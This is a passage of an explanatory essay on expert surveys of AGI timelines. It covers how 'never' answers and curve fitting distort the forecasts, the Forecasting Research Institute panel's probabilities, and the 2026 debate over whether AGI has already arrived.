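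The averages suggest that a few people still answered "never". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that in 2023 the median answer for a 90 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 50 years, while the mean was about 457,000. If "never" answers account for that mean, they made up about one in 220 answers. For a 50 per cent chance the mean was only 1,310 years, so none of the answers counted there can have been "never". The 2023 definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, which should have made "never" more popular. The lack of a "never" box is probably part of the reason it didn't, along with a decade of progress in AI.

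The curves can also lose these answers. Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve could not fit all three of a person's answers, it often matched two and missed the one for 10 or 90 per cent. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance within 10 years and a 50 per cent chance within 30, and says the chance will never reach 90 per cent. A gamma curve that fits the first two answers contradicts the third by reaching 90 per cent after about 70 years.

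The surveys are better evidence about typical dates, but the dates depend on the question. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, though the two sound nearly the same. In the group's next survey, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, those dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. In the latest one, though, people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because they publish less in the places where the group finds its respondents.

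Other surveys have asked about routes to AGI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence against that route, but someone could agree with the majority and still expect new methods to produce AGI within a decade.

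Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small poll from October 2026 in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI. While 52.4 per cent said it needed a fundamental breakthrough, only 3.9 per cent (four people) said it could not be achieved.

### The other 20 per cent

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026. The survey asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. The median was 80 per cent in both groups. If a majority does agree by then, the median expert expects it to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

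The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent. Multiplying the medians gives a rough combined forecast of 0.8 × 0.5, or a 40 per cent chance of agreement by 2050. If the panel agrees before 2100, the experts put the chance of agreement before 2065 at 75 per cent, which makes 60 per cent overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

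The remaining 20 per cent covers AGI that never arrives, AGI that arrives after 2100, and cases where AGI exists but most panelists refuse to say so. The definition is also demanding. A commercially available system would have to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that did this in all occupations but one would not count, and neither would one that its developer kept private. War, regulation or a deliberate halt could also prevent AGI even if no law of nature forbids it.

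A panelist who answers 80 per cent can therefore put at most 20 per cent on never, and may put almost nothing on it. The question is also about what panelists will say, which is not quite the same as what will be true. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, objected to how it reported an earlier question of this kind, and the institute corrected the wording.

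### Has AGI already arrived?

In September 2026 people began to argue about whether AGI had already arrived. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's high ARC-AGI-3 scores but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The Spanish newspaper Expansión ran the headline "AGI has arrived" that month, though the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra qualified. In the Cybernews poll a few weeks later, 22.3 per cent of the researchers said AGI already existed.

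The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how reliably these systems handle long, open-ended work, but much of it is about the definition of artificial general intelligence. The Cybernews poll was about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. A system could meet that standard and still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test in dozens of occupations.

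Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim to have AGI is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed. He is right about that. He also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as general. This proof matters less, because changing 1 per cent of the tasks can alter an average success rate by at most one percentage point, so the change only affects systems close to the pass mark.

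The probability of "never" also depends on the definition of AGI. A forecaster who thinks AGI already exists by the poll's definition has to give "never" a probability of zero on that question, but can consistently give it 10 per cent under the institute's definition.
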